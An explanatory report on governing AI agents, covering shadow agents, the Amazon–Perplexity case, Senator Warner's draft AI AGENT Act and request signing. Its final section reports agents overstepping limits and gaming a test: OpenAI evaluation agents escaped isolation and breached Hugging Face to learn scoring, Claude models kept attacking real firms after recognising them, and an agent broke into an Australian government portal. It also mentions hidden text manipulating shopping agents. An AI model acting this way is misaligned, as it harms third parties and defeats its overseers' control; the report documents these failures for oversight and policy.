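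The UAE's timetable may strain the system more than any missing technology. The government wants agents to transform half of its sectors, services and processes within two years. MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *UAE Advances Agentic AI Agenda With Federal Framework for Ministries* reports that a minister or agency head leads the implementation team in every federal body. Leaders who must meet an adoption target have a reason to approve doubtful agents, so it would help if the auditors did not report to them.

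### Three kinds of shadow agent

An unapproved, or shadow, agent may be one that staff brought in from outside, built on software the organisation already uses, or left running after its approval should have ended. These cases need different remedies.

| Kind | Example | Why the inventory misses it | What would help |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Tool that staff bring in** | An employee installs an agent on her work laptop to sort her email. | Nobody requested it. | Limits on what staff can install, and checks for unfamiliar software |
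| **Agent built on an approved platform** | A sales manager uses the firm's automation software to build an agent that reads customer records. | The inventory lists the platform but not what people build on it. | An automatic entry whenever someone creates an agent |
| **Approved agent left running** | An agent that planned an office move still reads the staff calendar a year later. | Its entry is out of date. | An approval that expires unless the owner renews it |

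Agents built on approved platforms are easy to overlook because their creators may not think of them as new software. *The Shadow AI Agent Problem in Enterprise Environments* (2026) describes agents that arrive as a plugin, a quick internal script or a feature that someone switches on in an existing product. Its publisher, the Cloud Security Alliance, a non-profit that promotes security in cloud computing and AI, recommends naming an owner, recording a purpose and reviewing permissions whenever and wherever an agent is created.

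Whether a forgotten agent counts as a shadow agent depends on what the organisation approved. If the approval was limited to one project or one owner, it ended when the project finished or that person stopped owning the agent. If the approval had no conditions or end date, the agent is arguably still approved even though nobody wants it. In Khaleej Times' *AI agents could be tricked into accessing sensitive UAE government data* (2026), Najyb Al Maskari, a cybersecurity official in Abu Dhabi, said people build agents for some purpose "and then they're just left to run". Such an agent is not yet ownerless, because the organisation still runs it and has to answer for it.

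### How common are shadow agents?

In January 2026 the Alliance collected 418 online responses from IT and security staff. Token Security, which sells software for finding and controlling AI agents, paid for the survey and helped to write the questions. Cloud Security Alliance's *Autonomous but Not Controlled* (2026) gives the main results:

- 68% had high confidence in their visibility into AI agents.
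- 82% had discovered shadow agents in the past year.
- 65% reported at least one incident involving an agent in the past year.

If these percentages all refer to the same 418 people, at least half of them claimed good visibility and had also found agents they had not known about. The Alliance sees this as misplaced confidence. But a team that searches its systems will find unknown agents that it would have missed without looking, and may then have good reason to feel confident.

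Cloud Security Alliance overstated the result in its press release headline by claiming that 82% of enterprises *have* unknown agents. The respondents had said that they discovered some during the year, and the release also reported that only 41% had done so more than once.

The Alliance's 82% may be too high, because people chose whether to take the online survey, and someone who has just found an unknown agent has more reason to answer questions about it. More volunteers would not remove that bias. If the Alliance had instead chosen 418 organisations at random and all of them had answered, the figure would probably be within about four percentage points of the true one. The survey also counts answers rather than agents, so a bank with one forgotten script counts the same as a bank with 500.

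The figure for incidents is even harder to interpret. Every respondent who reported an incident also reported a material effect on the business, which suggests that many did not count minor problems. The figure also varies between surveys. In another Cloud Security Alliance survey, 47% of respondents had experienced a security incident involving an agent in the past year, compared with 65% in the one that Token Security paid for.

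About half of the respondents (51%) reported shadow agents in internal automation or scripting environments, and 47% reported them in platforms built around language models. Organisations often run these systems themselves, so a ban on outside tools would miss many of the agents. However, security staff mostly find agents in places they can inspect, and they can rarely inspect an employee's personal account.

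The survey also suggests that organisations start agents more carefully than they retire them. Among respondents, 59% reported clear documentation of an agent's purpose and 68% reviewed permissions, but only 21% had a formal process for removing agents and 19% were highly confident that they fully retired them. Security staff have little reason to invent gaps in their own work, although Token Security has an interest in publicising those gaps.

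*AI Agents at Work 2026* reports a survey of 292 executives and 492 office workers in seven countries, commissioned in March by Okta, which sells identity and login software. Of the workers, 52% said they had used an AI tool for work without approval, while 90% of the executives were confident in their visibility into such tools. The workers' figure ranged from 67% in the United States to 31% in France. The survey counted chatbots and writing assistants as AI tools, so the share who had used an unapproved agent is probably lower. Every worker surveyed had also used AI in the previous three months, so the 52% is a poor estimate for office workers in general.

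The Alliance and Okta asked people about agents instead of counting them. Their surveys are good evidence that many security teams have come across shadow agents, but they cannot show what proportion of all agents lack approval. To measure that, an auditor with no product to sell could scan a random sample of organisations and compare the agents it found with each organisation's inventory.

### OpenClaw in China

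People can bring in a tool from outside very fast, as they did with OpenClaw, an open-source agent by the Austrian programmer Peter Steinberger. It takes instructions through chat apps such as Telegram and Slack and can automate everyday tasks, including research and customer enquiries. One Friday in March 2026, nearly 1,000 people queued outside Tencent's headquarters in Shenzhen to have it installed on their laptops, according to Fortune (2026). Chinese cloud companies launched their own versions, and local governments offered grants to start-ups that built apps for it.

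The same month, government agencies and state-owned companies, including the largest banks, received notices warning them against installing OpenClaw on office devices. Bloomberg Law's *China Moves to Curb OpenClaw AI Use at Banks, State Agencies* (2026) reports that several organisations also had to tell their superiors about existing installations so that these could be checked for security and possibly removed. Some employees were not allowed to install it on their personal phones either, according to ThePrint's *China restricts govt use of OpenClaw AI apps over security concerns* (2026).

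These details come from unnamed people. Parashuraman (2026), in *China moves to curb use of OpenClaw AI at banks, state agencies*, relayed Bloomberg's story for Reuters and added that Reuters could not immediately verify it. Tom's Hardware's *China bans OpenClaw from government computers and issues security guidelines* mentions other measures that were public, namely guidelines from the industry ministry's vulnerability database and a central bank warning about AI in finance. Its headline uses the word "bans", but the article describes a warning to state agencies and companies. The notices did not stop the public from using OpenClaw.

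The notices prohibited new installations and asked for information about existing ones, but an employee who expects trouble may remove the agent before anyone checks. The Online Citizen's *China restricts OpenClaw AI on government devices amid security concerns* (2026) reports that people on Chinese resale sites were charging to uninstall OpenClaw. If an employee removes the agent without telling anyone, the employer does not know which files it read or which keys to revoke. A promise not to penalise staff who reported an installation promptly would have produced a better record.

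Singapore took a more conditional approach. In May, IMDA published advice on OpenClaw that drew on the experience of government agencies and companies, including Grab and Microsoft. It recommends keeping the agent off main work devices, and off personal devices that hold sensitive data. It also recommends using several agents with narrow roles instead of one with unrestricted access. Where possible, the advice is to enforce human approval through the system, because an agent can bypass or "forget" an instruction in its prompt. A firm could follow most of this advice by running OpenClaw on a spare computer with separate accounts.

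### Prohibition or an approved alternative

A ban is quick to impose, and it makes sense when a product has known weaknesses and the data is sensitive. But staff still have the same work and the same reasons for wanting an agent.

Okta asked workers why they had used unapproved tools. Slow or difficult approval was a reason for 57%, and 49% said the approved tools did not meet their needs. Both are reasons to supply something better. However, 80% found their own accounts easier to use and 78% said their team considered using unapproved tools normal, and those habits might continue even after an approved agent is available. Only 6% had not known they needed approval, so repeating the rule would probably change little. Okta, which sells products for this purpose, recommends making the secure option the easiest one.

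Singapore's Government Technology Agency, GovTech, supplied approved agents in stages. It gave its own developers two coding agents in October 2025 and added Claude Code in April 2026. At first the developers could use agents only on lower-risk systems and could not connect them to outside tools through MCP servers. GovTech has since begun extending access to other agencies, with contractors to follow. It also simplified the approved way of connecting to outside tools, because the original set-up was complicated enough to discourage people from using it.

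IMDA's account of this programme does not include the number of unapproved agents the developers were using before or after it began. An agency could test whether supplying an approved agent reduces unapproved use by giving one to half of its departments in spring and the rest in autumn, then comparing unapproved use in the two groups over the summer. Until someone runs such a test, the case for approved alternatives rests largely on workers' explanations of their own behaviour.

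The evidence is still good enough to reject a general ban as the only measure. Many of the shadow agents in the Alliance's survey came from environments that organisations also use for legitimate work, and shutting those down would stop that work. A narrower ban is easier to defend if staff have another way to do the job. For example, a bank could keep OpenClaw off any computer that holds customer records and offer an approved assistant instead. Some tasks may have no acceptable agent, such as Dayos's security changes and the services the UAE has ruled out.

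### Work data at home

Suppose an employee emails herself a customer spreadsheet. At home, she asks an agent on her own computer to work out which customers are likely to leave. The firm has not approved the agent, but whether it is running inside the firm is debatable.

The location of the computer is a poor test of whether an agent is a shadow agent. An unapproved agent on an employee's computer at home is a shadow agent if it uses her password to enter the firm's customer database, because it is then working in the firm's systems. An unapproved agent on her work laptop is still a shadow agent when she takes it on a train.

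In the spreadsheet case, the agent never enters the firm's systems. She runs it on her own machine and is free to use it for her household accounts. Her mistake, if she made one, was to give it data she had no authority to share. Calling it a shadow agent would lead the security team to scan the firm's network, where they would not find it. The firm's rules may not settle whether she had that authority, because permission to work on the file at home may date from a time when the software on a home computer did not send files to another company's model.

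Okta's survey suggests that both versions of the case occur. Among workers who used unapproved AI tools, 39% had shared confidential company documents with an AI tool or agent, and more than 20% had shared login details. The firm can change a shared password or block unfamiliar devices, but it has no comparable way to retrieve the spreadsheet, which may remain in the agent's memory after the employee has left.

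Some of the Chinese notices reportedly extended the ban to personal devices, which would formally cover home computers. To enforce such a ban, a firm would have to inspect its employees' own machines or trust what employees said was on them.

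## When a user authorises an agent and a website refuses it

Websites have little control over the software their customers use, just as firms have little control over what employees run on their own computers. When a customer sends her agent to an online shop that forbids agents, the agent has a mandate from her but no access consent from the shop. Amazon's lawsuit against Perplexity over the Comet browser is the first such case that a US federal appeal court has decided.

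### How Comet shops on Amazon

Comet runs on the user's computer, like most browsers, and includes an agent called the Assistant. If a customer asks it to find a cheap kettle on Amazon, the Assistant takes screenshots of the page and sends them to Perplexity's servers, which send back instructions for using the site. The customer's browser then requests the next page from Amazon. According to Wilson Sonsini's *Ninth Circuit Addresses CFAA and Agentic AI Tools in Groundbreaking Decision* (2026), the appeal court found that Perplexity's servers never communicate directly with Amazon's, a detail on which much of the case depended.

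Amazon's terms require agents to identify themselves and keep to the public parts of its website, according to Cooley's *Court Finds AI Agent May Violate State Federal Law* (2026). Amazon says Perplexity's Comet broke both rules by working inside customers' accounts, where Amazon could not tell it from a person. Amazon tried technical blocks and sent Perplexity a cease-and-desist letter, but Comet kept shopping. Amazon also suspended some customers' accounts before changing its mind, according to IAPP's *Amazon Perplexity dispute raises questions over AI agent liability*. It sued Perplexity on 4 November 2025.

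Amazon argues that Comet enters private accounts covertly and puts customers' security at risk. Perplexity argues that customers are entitled to choose their own AI and that Amazon wants to protect its advertising. Perplexity said in a statement that AI agents "don't have eyeballs to see the pervasive advertising Amazon bombards its users with" (quoted in The Indian Express' *Amazon loses US court ban on Perplexity’s AI shopping tools*).

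### Three earlier cases on computer access

Amazon sued under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA), the federal anti-hacking law, and a similar California statute. The CFAA, passed in 1986, makes it an offence to obtain information by intentionally accessing a computer without authorisation or by exceeding authorised access. A company can also sue under the CFAA, but must show a loss of at least $5,000.

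The closest precedent is *Facebook v. Power Ventures*, decided in 2016 by the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeal court for the western states. Power Ventures ran a website that brought a person's social networks together. Users gave it access to their Facebook accounts, which it used to send promotional messages to their friends. Facebook sent a cease-and-desist letter and blocked the company's internet address, but Power Ventures switched to other addresses and carried on. The court held that the users' permission had arguably been enough at first, but that Power Ventures lacked authorisation once Facebook had expressly told it to stop.

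The judges compared Power Ventures to a man who wants to fetch a friend's jewellery from her safe deposit box. He has her key and her permission, but the bank throws him out for bringing a shotgun. To go back in, he needs the bank's permission as well as his friend's. The court added that breaking a website's terms of use does not by itself violate the CFAA. Under this precedent, a letter to a particular company therefore carries more weight than a general rule against agents.

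The Supreme Court narrowed the CFAA in *Van Buren v. United States* (2021). A police sergeant in Georgia had used his valid login to look up a number plate in a police database in return for money, which was a forbidden purpose. The Court held that he had not exceeded his authorised access, because the test is whether someone may enter a part of a computer at all, whatever their reason. It left open whether only a technical barrier, such as a password, can close off part of a computer or whether a contract can too. The answer could matter for shopping agents, since a customer's agent has her password and may be barred only by a clause in the shop's terms.

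The company hiQ collected public LinkedIn profiles to predict which employees might leave their jobs. In *hiQ v. LinkedIn* (2022), the Ninth Circuit held that the CFAA's ban on access without authorisation probably does not apply to pages that anyone can read without logging in. An agent that compares prices on public pages is therefore unlikely to violate the CFAA in the western states. The decision did not settle whether the ban applies behind a login, where Comet makes its purchases. Contract law also still applied to hiQ, and a lower court later found that it had broken LinkedIn's user agreement.

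### From the injunction to the amended complaint

On 9 March 2026 Judge Maxine Chesney relied on *Power Ventures* to grant Amazon an injunction against Perplexity. As in that case, customers had given their permission, the platform had withdrawn its permission by letter, and the company had continued to access the platform. According to Jones Day's *Authorized by the User, Blocked by the Platform* (2026), she barred Perplexity from using agents to access Amazon's systems and ordered it to destroy the data its agents had obtained there.

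The order never took effect. Chesney suspended it for a week, and the Ninth Circuit then put it on hold during the appeal, as Bloomberg Law's *Judges Let Perplexity AI Shopping Bots Stay on Amazon for Now* (2026) reported. Perplexity told the appeal court that the injunction would let platforms use criminal law against competing technology that their own users had chosen, according to PPC Land's *Perplexity fights back* (2026). Organisations including the American Civil Liberties Union and Mozilla, maker of the Firefox browser, filed briefs supporting Perplexity.

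The Ninth Circuit vacated the injunction on 4 August. Its reasoning had four steps:

1. The user's browser communicates with Amazon's servers, and Perplexity's servers communicate only with the Assistant.
2. The CFAA applies to a person who accesses a computer, so a tool cannot be the one that gains access, however advanced it is.
3. The person who accesses Amazon is therefore the user, with the Assistant's help.
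4. Amazon is unlikely to show that Perplexity accessed its computers at all, so it does not matter under the CFAA whether Amazon had authorised Perplexity to do so.

This differs from *Power Ventures*, where the company had connected to Facebook from its own computers. The judges also pointed out that the CFAA is a criminal law, so courts should resolve doubts about its meaning in the defendant's favour. A ruling for Amazon could have exposed customers to prosecution for helping Perplexity gain access. Judge Milan Smith added that an injunction "would impair consumer choice and needlessly limit development of a nascent technology", as MediaPost reported.

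The third step makes the result depend on where the software runs. An agent running in its provider's data centre could buy the same kettle for the same customer, but the provider's computers would contact Amazon directly, as Power Ventures' computers had contacted Facebook. The customer might not notice the difference. The law firm Wilson Sonsini advises agent companies to avoid such direct connections.

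IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, pointed out another possible way around the ruling. In *Ryanair v. Booking Holdings*, a case about ticket data behind a login, a different court held that a company can be liable for directing someone else to violate the CFAA, an anti-hacking law. To use that argument against Perplexity, Amazon would presumably have to show that its customers had violated the CFAA by shopping in their own accounts.

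Amazon asked the full Ninth Circuit to reconsider, and on 10 September the court left the ruling in place. On 21 September Amazon filed an amended complaint. *Amazon blocks Muse and takes Perplexity back to court* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Amazon accused Perplexity of misleading the appeal court, citing evidence from Perplexity's own servers.

*Perplexity Fights Uphill To Avoid Amazon Suit Over AI Tool* (Eslinger, 2026) reports that, at a hearing on 20 November, the judge indicated that at least one of Amazon's claims, concerning the conduct of Perplexity's employees, might be viable. *Amazon's iOS Claims Against Perplexity Clear Dismissal Bid* (Eslinger, 2026), published on 1 December, reports that the judge dismissed some claims but allowed those about the Assistant on iPhones and iPads to proceed. Amazon must still prove them. If a phone version of the Assistant turned out to contact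 Amazon from Perplexity's servers, the August reasoning would not protect it.

### Amazon blocks Muse

On 20 September, Amazon started blocking Muse, Meta's personal agent, without waiting for a court ruling. It had asked Meta to remove Amazon from the places where Muse could shop, and Meta had declined. Muse users began seeing a pop-up saying that continued access by an "unauthorized AI agent" violated Amazon's Conditions of Use, "to which our customers have agreed". Bishop (2026) was the first to report the pop-up, in *Amazon blocks Meta’s Muse AI assistant in new standoff over agentic shopping*.

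The pop-up relies on contract law, which the August ruling did not affect. But the customers agreed to the conditions, so they are the obvious people for Amazon to sue, and few shops want to sue their customers. To succeed against the company behind the agent, Amazon would need to show that the company had also accepted the conditions, or use a different claim. Wilson Sonsini mentions interference with someone else's contract and trespass to chattels (wrongly interfering with another person's property, in this case Amazon's servers).

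Amazon also complains that Muse does not identify itself and appears to store customers' login details. Meta says that the details go into secure storage, where Muse can use them without seeing them. Both companies could be right, because Meta can store a password without showing it to the model. This makes it harder for a manipulated agent to reveal the password, but Muse is still using the customer's login.

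### The agent as the user's hand

The argument for letting Comet and Muse in has three premises:

1. A customer may log in to her account, look around and buy things.
2. If she may do something on a website, she may use a tool to help her do it.
3. An agent that follows her instructions is a tool.
4. *Conclusion:* the agent may go wherever she may.

Few people would dispute the first premise. The second explains why a blind customer can use software that reads the page aloud. The Ninth Circuit accepted something close to the third when it said that the customer is the one who accesses Amazon, but it was only interpreting two anti-hacking laws. Permission to enter does not always include permission to bring equipment. A museum, for example, can admit a visitor but forbid her tripod. So the second premise is too broad if the website's terms exclude a particular tool.

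Security and load are better reasons to doubt the third premise. Unlike a customer's own hand, Comet's Assistant sends pictures of her account to another company. In November 2026 users filed a class action alleging that Comet sent Perplexity the full address of every page they visited, even if they had switched off access to their browsing history and never opened the Assistant. Engadget's *Perplexity hit with class action lawsuit over Comet browser's privacy lapse* notes that such addresses can contain search terms, passwords or account numbers. The claim is unproven, but it illustrates a risk the customer may not know she is taking.

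Even if a customer is entitled to risk her own data, her agent can create work for others who did not choose it. If hidden text in a product review causes the agent to order ten televisions, Amazon has to handle the returns and the card company has to sort out the payment. An agent can also make far more requests than a person. If Anna's thousand copies each checked a price once a minute, they would send Amazon 60,000 requests an hour.

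The objection about load justifies a limit on requests, which Amazon could apply to people and machines alike, but not the exclusion of an agent that looks at five kettles and buys one. Security is a stronger reason to refuse, but it varies from product to product, so it is a better argument for setting a standard for agents than for banning them all.

### The owner's right to refuse

The opposing argument starts from property:

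1. Amazon owns its servers and pays to run them.
2. An owner may decide who uses its property and on what terms.
3. An agent that another company built and directs is a separate visitor, even if a customer sent it.
4. *Conclusion:* Amazon may turn the agent away.

Amazon says that other industries already work this way. Its spokesperson Lara Hendrickson compared agents to food delivery apps and online travel agencies, which ordinarily need a business to opt in before they sell its products, according to The Business Times' *Amazon blocks Meta’s Muse AI agent from its retail site* (2026). The comparison is imperfect, because a delivery app runs its own shop, while Comet uses the customer's existing Amazon account, more like a friend doing the shopping for her.

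The second premise is open to an objection about competition. Amazon makes its own shopping agents and earns advertising money from people who browse its pages, so it may want to refuse a rival's agent even if that agent is safe. Customers of a small bookshop that refuses agents can easily go elsewhere, but a refusal by Amazon shuts the makers of rival agents out of the world's largest online marketplace. US law already requires some owners, such as phone companies, to serve the public without unreasonable discrimination.

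Amazon's own practice weakens its case for opt-in. Its Buy for Me feature buys from other companies' websites. Digital Trends' *Amazon just kicked Meta’s AI shopper out of the digital mall* reports that Amazon says its external shopping feature identifies itself and lets brands opt *out*. Amazon's agent could therefore shop on the website of a brand that has never heard of the feature. However, Amazon asked Meta to leave and Meta refused, so Meta did not meet even this weaker standard.

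How much competition is at stake is not yet clear. The Business Times reports that consumers mostly use agents for research and do not let them buy, so Amazon loses little business by refusing them. If that changes, agents will buy from other shops, and Amazon may want to admit them even without a new law. Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, said in April that it was in talks with agent companies, though he complained that agents often got prices wrong.

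### Senator Warner's AI AGENT Act

On 29 June 2026, Senator Mark Warner of Virginia proposed a compromise, the *AI AGENT Act of 2026*. It would give people a right to appoint an agent on a large platform, but only from a provider registered with the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces US consumer protection law. A platform is large if it has had more than 50 million US customers or subscribers in any month of the past year. The draft covers consumer services such as shops, social media, personal finance and AI. It would apply to Amazon, but the bookshop could still refuse agents.

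The appointed agent could manage purchases, posts and account settings "on the same terms as a user", with no greater access than the user has. The platform would have to provide an interface for the agent. If the platform connected its own agent, it would have to offer competing agents an equivalent connection.

Registration works like a licence in that it is a condition of access. The FTC could let providers register by vouching for themselves (self-attestation), and the FTC or an approved certifier would then have up to 180 days to evaluate the registration. The draft does not make clear whether an agent can start work in the meantime. A careless provider could have access to millions of accounts for up to six months before anybody examined it if so, while a new company may otherwise have to wait up to six months for its first customer.

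The certifiers would publish standards for agents and assess providers periodically. A certified provider would be presumed to be meeting its duties unless someone else proved otherwise. No single provider or platform could own a certifier or supply most of its revenue, but a certifier could still earn 45% of its income from one provider that it assesses.

The draft's definition of a provider includes someone who runs an agent only for herself. If Anna set up an open-source agent on her laptop to shop on Amazon, she would have to register with the FTC. A simplified form of self-attestation might make this bearable for her, but the FTC would also have to evaluate thousands of hobbyists' registrations.

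#### Duties to the user

An agent would owe its user duties like those of a trustee. It could not benefit itself at her expense, cause her reasonably foreseeable harm, or act against her instructions or reasonable expectations. It would have to record its actions and show her the record on request. It could use her data only to provide the service, so its provider could not sell the data or use it for advertising. It could not pass her authority to another company's agent without her express permission.

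A provider could not escape these duties through its terms of service, even if the user accepted them. The shopping bot that paid $31.43 for a dozen eggs might well have acted against its user's reasonable expectations, but her remedy is less clear. Under the draft, she could complain to the FTC, which could deregister a provider if the provider or its agent broke their duties. When setting a fine, the FTC would count each affected user as a separate violation.

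#### When a platform could refuse

A platform could refuse or cut off an agent if its provider had not registered, if it repeatedly facilitated fraud or malicious activity, or if the customer had withdrawn her consent. It could also refuse an agent that failed the platform's privacy and security standards, which it would have to file with the FTC for publication. After each refusal on this ground, the platform would have to report its reasons to the FTC and give the provider time to fix the problem, provisionally set at 14 days in the draft. The platform could keep the agent out during that time, and the provider could appeal to the FTC.

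These rules would sort Amazon's complaints about Muse as follows, if Meta registered and the customer had appointed Muse.

| Amazon's complaint | Could Amazon refuse Muse for this reason? |
|---|---|
| **Meta did not ask first.** | No. The customer's appointment would be enough. |
| **Muse does not identify itself.** | Possibly. The FTC's rules would require Muse to make verifiable requests for access. |
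| **Muse appears to store login details.** | Only if this broke a security standard that Amazon had filed. Meta could fix it or appeal. |
| **Muse collects account data.** | Not if it needed the data for the customer's task. |
| **Muse bypasses personalised shopping pages.** | No. |

Heavy traffic is not a reason for refusal, but a platform could set reasonable limits and charge agents that exceeded them. The *AI AGENT Act Section-by-Section* from Senator Warner's office gives the example of an agent that checks a product's price thousands of times an hour. The charge would have to be proportionate to the platform's costs and risks.

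Amazon's public position that a business should decide whether to take part conflicts with the draft's main principle. The draft would also require platforms to admit agents before anyone had decided who pays when an agent makes a mistake, such as ordering ten televisions. According to Warner's office, the FTC would set up a working group with other agencies to propose ways to protect businesses from fraud, misuse and mistakes.

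The security ground could become too strong or too weak. Amazon could write a standard that its own agents met easily and its rivals' did not, and each rival would have to appeal to the FTC. The FTC could overturn a refusal that was arbitrary or unsupported by the evidence, but a small provider might run out of money first. But if the FTC readily overturned refusals, platforms would hesitate to exclude a dangerous agent, because a wrongful refusal that affected a million customers would count as a million violations.

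Warner published the text as a discussion draft to invite comments. It has no bill number and names no committee. The statement on its first page that he "introduced" the bill is standard wording for Senate drafts and does not show that he has done so.

### Signed requests

A right of access is of little use if a platform cannot tell a registered agent from an impostor. Under Amazon's terms, one way for an agent to identify itself is the user-agent string, a line of text that gives the name of a browser or agent. The string does not prove identity, because a fraudster's program can send the name Muse and Muse can send the name Chrome.

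A digital signature is much harder to fake. The best-known scheme for agents is Web Bot Auth, which engineers at Cloudflare, a company that protects websites from unwanted traffic, and elsewhere are developing through the Internet Engineering Task Force. It builds on a 2024 standard for signing web requests and has four steps:

1. The agent's provider creates two linked keys. It keeps one secret and publishes the other on its own website.
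2. The agent uses the secret key to sign each request it sends.
3. The website looks up the published key and checks the signature.
4. The website admits the agent, limits it or refuses it, according to its own rules.

The signature covers the website's address and an expiry time, so someone who copies it cannot use it on a different site or after it expires. OpenAI began signing requests from its ChatGPT agent this way in 2025.

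A signature shows which provider sent the agent but not which customer, if any, asked for the kettle. The website also needs proof of delegation to establish that. Warner's draft would give NIST 180 days to identify or develop standards for such proof, for checking whether an agent is registered, and for telling platforms at once when a user withdraws her permission.

Agents that run on the customer's own computer are harder to fit into this scheme. If Perplexity put its secret key in every copy of Comet, somebody would extract it and use it to sign requests from other software. If Perplexity's servers signed each request instead, they would be more directly involved in every visit to Amazon, and Perplexity won its appeal largely because they were not part of that exchange. Giving each copy its own key would avoid both problems, but Perplexity would have to issue and revoke millions of keys.

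An honest agent also has little reason to sign while websites are free to refuse it. Signing makes the agent easier to block, while a competitor that imitates a person may get through. Warner's draft would change this on the largest platforms, which could turn away unregistered agents but would need a reason to refuse a registered one. The draft would not help the agent booking a ticket to Madrid if the airline had fewer than 50 million US customers, because the airline could check the agent's signature and still refuse to sell to it.

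## Authorised agents that act beyond their authority

An approved agent takes an out-of-scope action when it goes beyond its mandate or access consent. The €900 business-class seat was a mild example, since an airline can check an agent's signature and proof of delegation and still sell it a ticket that nobody asked for. In more serious cases in 2026, agents that OpenAI and Anthropic were running internally broke into the computers of other companies and an Australian government agency.

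### Four causes

The booking agent could end up buying the €900 seat for at least four reasons, and each calls for a different remedy.

| Cause | How the agent comes to buy the seat | What would have prevented it |
|---|---|---|
| **Vague mandate** | The employee asks for a comfortable flight and names no price. | A clearer instruction |
| **Misconfigured boundary** | The firm tells the agent that the company card will decline anything it may not buy, but nobody has set the card's limit. | A test of whether the card really declines |
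| **Manipulation** | Hidden text on a travel site tells the agent that the employer has approved an upgrade. | Accepting approvals only from the employer's own system |
| **Disregarded limit** | The agent has an instruction to spend at most €300, finds no seat at that price and buys this one anyway. | A model that follows its instructions more reliably |

A working card limit of €300 would block the purchase in every row, which is why firms rely on credentials with a narrow scope. But a card cannot enforce a requirement such as "comfortable". The causes also combine, because an agent that ignores an instruction does damage only if nothing blocks it. An investigator can therefore often blame the model, the barrier or both. A developer has some reason to emphasise the barrier, because that is easier to repair than the model.

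### OpenAI's agents at Hugging Face

OpenAI had authorised its agents to attack practice software in a closed environment as part of ExploitGym, a test of how well a model can find and exploit security weaknesses. OpenAI gave them no internet access and meant them to work separately. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the agents found ways to contact one another and reach the internet. From 11 July they broke into Hugging Face and obtained some private data and login credentials. They also used four accounts on other services, as OpenAI (2026) had disclosed in July.

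A vague mandate explains little of this. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) spent six days examining the agents' records at OpenAI. In *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, they report that the agents recognised the attack as out of scope and unethical, but that more than 90% of the 533 agents active on a shared message board at the time quickly joined in. The agents' main aim seems to have been to learn how the test was scored, so that they could pass tasks they could not solve.

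Some of those tasks may have had no solution. Of the 898 tasks, 198 had never been solved by any OpenAI model, and those 198 made up 93% of the tasks the agents discussed on the board. OpenAI's training may also have encouraged the behaviour. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that models sometimes received rewards after getting results in ways OpenAI had not intended.

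The agents' written reasoning shows confusion about who can authorise what. One wrote that the attack was "arguably unauthorized", then returned to its goal. Another waited until a fellow agent posted "GO", then wrote "GO authorization arrived!" The agent that posted "GO" had no permission to enter Hugging Face, so it could not authorise another agent to do so. Some agents refused to take part.

Hugging Face noticed the attack before OpenAI did. It contained the intrusion, reported it to law enforcement and disclosed it on 16 July without knowing whose agents were responsible, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*. OpenAI's security staff received an alert about their own systems on 19 July and connected it to the attack the next day. OpenAI announced its involvement on 21 July.

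OpenAI had earlier chances to intervene. In late May one of its teams saw an agent using an improvised message board and agents reaching the internet without permission. On 27 June a monitoring tool raised an alert, but the staff on call decided the evaluation could continue. OpenAI believes its current monitoring would have alerted staff more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. However, it has used its findings about this incident to improve its monitors, so they may work less well on other kinds of incident.

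### Anthropic's misconfigured tests

OpenAI's announcement led Anthropic to review 141,006 of its own test runs. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that Claude models had entered the real systems of three organisations in six of those runs.

Anthropic had authorised the models to break into a fictional company's computers and retrieve a hidden piece of information. In its instructions, Anthropic told them that the environment was a simulation without internet access, but set no limits on where they could look. The environment did have internet access, because of a misunderstanding between Anthropic and Irregular, the firm that supplied it.

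The models responded differently to evidence that their targets were real:

- Claude Opus 4.7 entered the systems of a real company that shared its name with the fictional target. It took login credentials and gained access to a database containing several hundred rows of live data. In all four of its runs it eventually recognised that the system was real, and in none did it stop for that reason.
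- Claude Mythos 5 published harmful software that ran on 15 real systems. One belonged to a security company, whose credentials the model then used to go further into that company's systems.
- An unreleased research model broke into one company's application, but stopped when it concluded that the company had nothing to do with the test.

Anthropic began its review on 23 July and identified all three cases by the next day. It sent notices on 27 July and published its account on 30 July. The two organisations it managed to reach had not noticed the intrusions.

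In July, Anthropic described these cases as closer to an operational failure than an alignment failure, in which a model's behaviour departs from what its developer intends. On 9 September it disclosed a fourth case, from January, which it had missed because its first review left out a set of test sessions, according to CNA's *Anthropic discloses fourth AI hacking incident missed in earlier review*. By then its explanation had changed, and it named two recurring problems in the models themselves, recklessness and "biased reasoning", in which Claude discounted signs that it was on the live internet. The open connection explains how the models reached real companies, but not why Opus 4.7 carried on after recognising that it had reached one.

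### The Services Australia portal

OpenAI asked an internal agent to research public spending on medical care. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* reports that the agent first tried and failed to get non-public data from the Australian Institute of Health and Welfare. Early on 19 June, Australian time, it broke into a government statistics portal for Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme, and retrieved public and non-public data. OpenAI found no evidence that the agent had seen patients' records.

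A request for research implies permission to read published figures, and perhaps to ask a statistician for more, but hardly to break into a closed system. Even if OpenAI had wanted the agent to break in, only the portal's owner, Services Australia, could have consented to the access.

OpenAI's security team had recorded the breach by 12 August. It emailed Services Australia on 10 September, 83 days after the breach, using an address meant for tip-offs from the public. Staff found the email the following afternoon. They confirmed the weakness on 15 September and took the portal offline that evening. Advisers to the responsible minister heard about the breach on 17 September, and the prime minister's office and Australia's AI Safety Institute heard on 19 September.

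On 6 October OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, told a parliamentary inquiry that the company had wanted to understand more of the facts before contacting anyone. Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry* reports that he agreed the breach might otherwise have gone undiscovered. OpenAI now gives notice before it has all the facts. It told the New South Wales government about a later hack within 48 hours, according to KBC's *OpenAI admits response to Australian government hacks ‘not good enough’*.

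Services Australia did not want the news to come out early either. On 18 September its head of information security wrote that he would ask OpenAI to publish nothing "without mutual agreement". The agency had taken the portal offline three days earlier, so it had less reason to ask for even a short silence than it would have had while the weakness was open.

### Who found out and when

| Case | When the agents acted | When the developer knew | When the affected organisation learned | When the public learned |
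|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Hugging Face** | From 11 July | 20 July | By 16 July, from its own monitoring | 16 July, and OpenAI's role on 21 July |
| **Services Australia** | 19 June | By 12 August | 10 September, by email | Late September |
| **Anthropic's three organisations** | From April | 24 July | 27 July, for the two that Anthropic reached | 30 July |
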